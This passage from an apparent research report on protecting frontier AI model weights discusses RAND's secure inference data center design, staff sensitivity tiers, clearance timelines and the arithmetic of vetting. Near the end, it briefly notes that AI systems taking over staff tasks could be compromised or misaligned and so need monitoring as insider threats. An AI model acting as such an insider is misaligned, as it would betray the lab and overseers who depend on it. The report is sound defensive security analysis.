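The approach is also easier to apply to answering requests than to research or training. Answering requests repeats the same calculation, so a lab might need only a few kernels for each model. Researchers who study how a model works need to see its intermediate results, which a fused kernel hides. Training methods change often, and each change would need a new verified kernel. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of fused kernels for all these uses as an open question.

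### RAND's data center for finished models

A lab could also start smaller, by securing only a data center that runs trained models to answer requests. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible." In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for an SL5 data center and concluded that a developer could build one with proven technology. The two judgments are compatible because the 2024 report was about protecting a whole lab, while the new design protects only models that have finished training.

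The design divides the building's systems into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. In a typical arrangement, prompts enter through one diode and replies leave through another. A hacker who sends in a malicious prompt can't get anything back through the same diode, and the outgoing line is a natural place to limit bandwidth. RAND also wants machine-checked proofs for the rules that govern messages between the parts. Engineers would design the critical components from the overall concept down to the circuits and leave out every feature the building doesn't need.

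AI is better suited to this than to hardening an existing lab. The software is fixed, so a model could audit all of it once, and engineers wouldn't have to keep merging updates into it. Leaving out unnecessary features also makes the proofs shorter. Construction and hardware would still take time, and custom circuits would have to be manufactured, perhaps after a separate wait for a factory.

RAND's summary of the design gives no price or building schedule and doesn't assign any of the work to AI. RAND advises starting detailed design and prototyping, so "today" refers to the technology, and such a building would open later. The closest cost estimate is Nevo's, which is tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities that would also train models. The smaller pilots he proposes, like RAND's design, would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. He also proposes that the government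 study whether it could convert existing buildings.

RAND says the design's limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out general use, which makes it a poor fit for a lab's everyday research. RAND recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change their code every day would need something closer to the task force's broader network. Anthropic's isolated prototype is closer to that network but lacks the physical protection.

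If a lab trains a model in an SL3 data center and then moves it to a secure one, spies will have had months to copy the weights before the move. Nevo expects pilot buildings to serve partly as emergency shelters for models whose importance becomes clear only after training, which would protect them from later theft. A lab that expects its next model to be the one worth stealing needs a secure training site before the run begins.

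## Vetting staff: sensitivity levels and government clearances

Shielded rooms and tamper-proof chips do little to stop an insider whose job is to enter the room and look after the chip. Insiders already have a badge, a working account and colleagues who expect to see them near the weights. Some join a lab in order to spy, and others give in to bribes or threats later. Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent that may have spent decades developing its access, so a few years without incident at a company do little to prove that an employee is trustworthy.

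### Five tiers

Under the draft SL5 standard, a lab gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for weight custodians, who handle the model weights. Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the US government's security clearance form. The lab checks the answers against the sources a private company may lawfully consult.

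| Level | Screening | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Interviews with the person and with references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

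The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern. At the lowest levels, monitoring means periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the lab closely watches what people do in restricted systems. According to NIST's guidance, which the draft builds on, some insiders show open resentment or quarrel with colleagues before they commit a crime. Personnel records can therefore help with monitoring too, though using them raises privacy concerns.

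The draft also includes rules that would force a spy who passed vetting to recruit or fool a colleague. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Two authorized people must be present at all times in a Red Zone, the shielded area that holds the secure network. Everyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair technicians, needs a continuous escort from someone at SenL-5.

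### What a company can't look up

Thiergart and colleagues consider the five levels the closest a private company can come to a government clearance program, but they leave open whether that is close enough for SL5. A company can search court records and call former employers, but if an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer abroad, the only people in the United States who know are probably in an intelligence agency. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts, agreements to share information or new laws.

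The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a preview of a later version, divides vetting into two paths. In one, the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve, which gives the strongest assurance. In the other, the lab uses the SenL system on its own, though it would still benefit greatly from government information.

A lab can't get clearances for its staff on its own. According to RAND, an applicant must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as a sponsor. A company's model weights aren't normally classified, so working with them wouldn't qualify anyone. In a June 2026 memorandum, however, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, and listed help with vetting as one option. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government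 could keep the sensitive evidence and send the lab only a recommendation.

### How long a clearance takes

No lab has published how long vetting to this standard takes, so the US clearance system is the best available comparison. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the government's background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a news site for clearance holders, reported the agency's 2026 average times for contractors, in days.

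| Step | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (collecting and submitting the forms) | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication (deciding whether to approve the person) | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Investigators may examine a person's jobs, finances, travel, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal conduct, and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Yet for contractors, deciding on the evidence now takes longer than collecting it, and much of the decision time is probably spent waiting for an adjudicator to open the file.

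Government-wide averages are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, in early 2026, against a target of 75 days. That figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that the figure also includes a very large number of military recruits, which makes it a poor guide for contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant reliability issues in the official data in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

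### What the reform has shortened

The government has been trying to speed up vetting since 2018 through a program called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The clearest recent gain is in investigations. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the average investigation for a high-risk position fell from 157 days to 90, and the whole process fell from 220 days to 148. Investigations account for 67 of the 72 days saved, while the other steps together went from about 63 days to 58. These comparisons are approximate because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same agencies.

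Clearance times improved less for contractors. ClearanceJobs put the average for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases at 249 days in late 2024 (*How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance*, 2024) and 227 days a year later, although adjudication slowed (*How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance*, 2026). Earlier gains have also disappeared. ExecutiveGov reported in 2020 that the Top Secret average had fallen to 135 days from 305 the year before.

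The reform's automated record checks have saved some work but also created more. Instead of reinvestigating people every few years, the government now enrolls them in continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records and alert staff to anything new. In the spring of 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complained to DCSA that nobody could tell them when it would resolve an alert, and that an open alert could stop an employee from moving to a new project.

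Another tool, eVetting, adjudicates simpler cases automatically and gets people to work weeks sooner. By mid-2026, 39 of the council's 68 target agencies were using it. An AI researcher with relatives and bank accounts in two countries is unlikely to count as a simple case. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO statement to Congress, reports that the computer system meant to support the whole reform was due in 2019 and that the Pentagon now hopes to finish it in fiscal 2027.

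The government's most effective shortcut is to let people start before their vetting is complete. About 80 percent of new workers begin after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few productive record checks, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary decision took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions in the spring of 2026. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access if the lab adds other controls. Temporary access can last longer than intended, though. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report that one aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process.

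### What AI could do

A DCSA official said in June that AI could cut parts of vetting from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The plan is for AI to make what the official called "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a person. The official was describing what the agency intends to do, and its published averages don't yet show how much time AI saves.

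A lab could first use a model to check an applicant's disclosure form. About 3 percent of government cases are returned because of missing fingerprints, incomplete forms and similar mistakes, and each takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve. A model could catch most of these errors before the applicant submits the form. It could then search court records, company registers and publications in many languages and compare the results with the form. If someone lists three years at a university but published papers from a different institute during that time, the model can flag the discrepancy in minutes. A person still has to ask about it, because the explanation may be an innocent exchange visit.

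Interviews are harder to speed up. A model can suggest questions, transcribe the answers and point out where two references disagree, but the lab still has to wait for a former manager to return a call. After the interviews, the model can draft a summary for the person who decides. Judging by the contractor figures, these summaries might help more than faster searches. A Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days if AI made the investigation instantaneous and changed nothing else.

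Once someone has access, a model can watch for unusual behavior around the clock. The government's backlog of unresolved alerts suggests that a lab should hire people to investigate alerts before it turns on more monitoring.

Better models won't give a lab the legal authority to question a foreign government or open an intelligence file. Someone who has handled sensitive material for ten years without trouble has also given the lab evidence that a model can't get from a new hire's past, however carefully it reads. Patient spies can build a good record too, which is one reason the draft keeps monitoring and two-person rules in place after vetting ends.

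### Polygraphs, consent and foreign staff

The CIA gives its applicants polygraph tests, but a lab generally can't, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from requiring or requesting them. The act has a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, when the employer reasonably suspects the employee. It also lets federal agencies test the staff of some defense and intelligence contractors, so a lab with a classified contract might have some of its staff tested. The ban may matter little, since the National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs weren't accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

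Consent rules may matter more. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm for certain background reports has to tell the person what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment, according to Just Security. A model can prepare the notice and the consent form, but the applicant still has to sign. Some states also regulate automated decisions about employees, so using AI to screen staff may add legal work. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois.

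Many of the people a lab wants to vet come from abroad. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Government clearances may not be an option for them, since Executive Order 12968 generally limits clearances to US citizens.

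A foreign employee who passes vetting may still need an export license. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign staff lost access too. Faster vetting would not have prevented this interruption, which lasted until the department lifted the order on June 30.

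Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality, and reserving the deepest checks for the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. That would help labs keep foreign researchers, but it requires more judgment in each case than a nationality rule, so it would probably slow adjudication.

### Vetting 500 people or 100

If 500 people at a lab need SenL-5 and its vetting team can clear 20 a month, vetting them takes 25 months. If AI takes over tasks that used to need direct access, as in Redwood's proposal, and only 100 people keep their access, vetting takes five months. The table also includes a lab that keeps 250 people at SenL-5 and a vetting team that works twice as fast with AI's help.

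| People who need SenL-5 | Months at 20 people a month | Months at 40 people a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 |

Cutting the list from 500 people to 100 saves as much time as making the team five times faster. The table leaves out how long each case takes from start to finish. If a case takes three months and the team starts 20 a month, the lab needs 27 months to vet 500 people and seven to vet 100.

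For access to the weights alone, 100 people seems realistic, and some of RAND's experts wanted far fewer. But moving the other 400 down one level, to SenL-4, would save little because it requires the same kinds of interviews. They would have to drop to SenL-3 or below to save more.

The Red Zones are a bigger obstacle. Researchers' computers are inside them, so even a researcher who never touches the weights would need the top level to work at a desk without an escort. Escorts are a poor alternative because each one takes up the time of someone who has been through the longest vetting.

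Keeping two authorized people in a zone around the clock also takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for vacations and illness. Ten such zones would need at least 84 of the 100.

Staff who lose access to the weights still need vetting because, as RAND notes, people also carry training know-how in their heads. The AI that replaces them needs monitoring too, as it could be compromised or misaligned, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat.

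A lab that followed the March draft might therefore need to vet about 100 custodians and 150 researchers who have to work inside the Red Zones. At 20 people a month, that would take 12.5 months, half the original time. The preview of the later version requires vetting for people with unescorted access to the weight enclaves, which are much smaller than the whole network. If the task force also relaxes the entry rule for the other rooms, the figure of 100 would be much more plausible.

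The lab can start vetting before it settles how many people will need access. During the first five months, it could vet the people who will certainly keep their access while engineers build the tools that let others work without it. It would need to test the tools properly in that time, because anyone who turned out to need access after all would join the end of the vetting queue.
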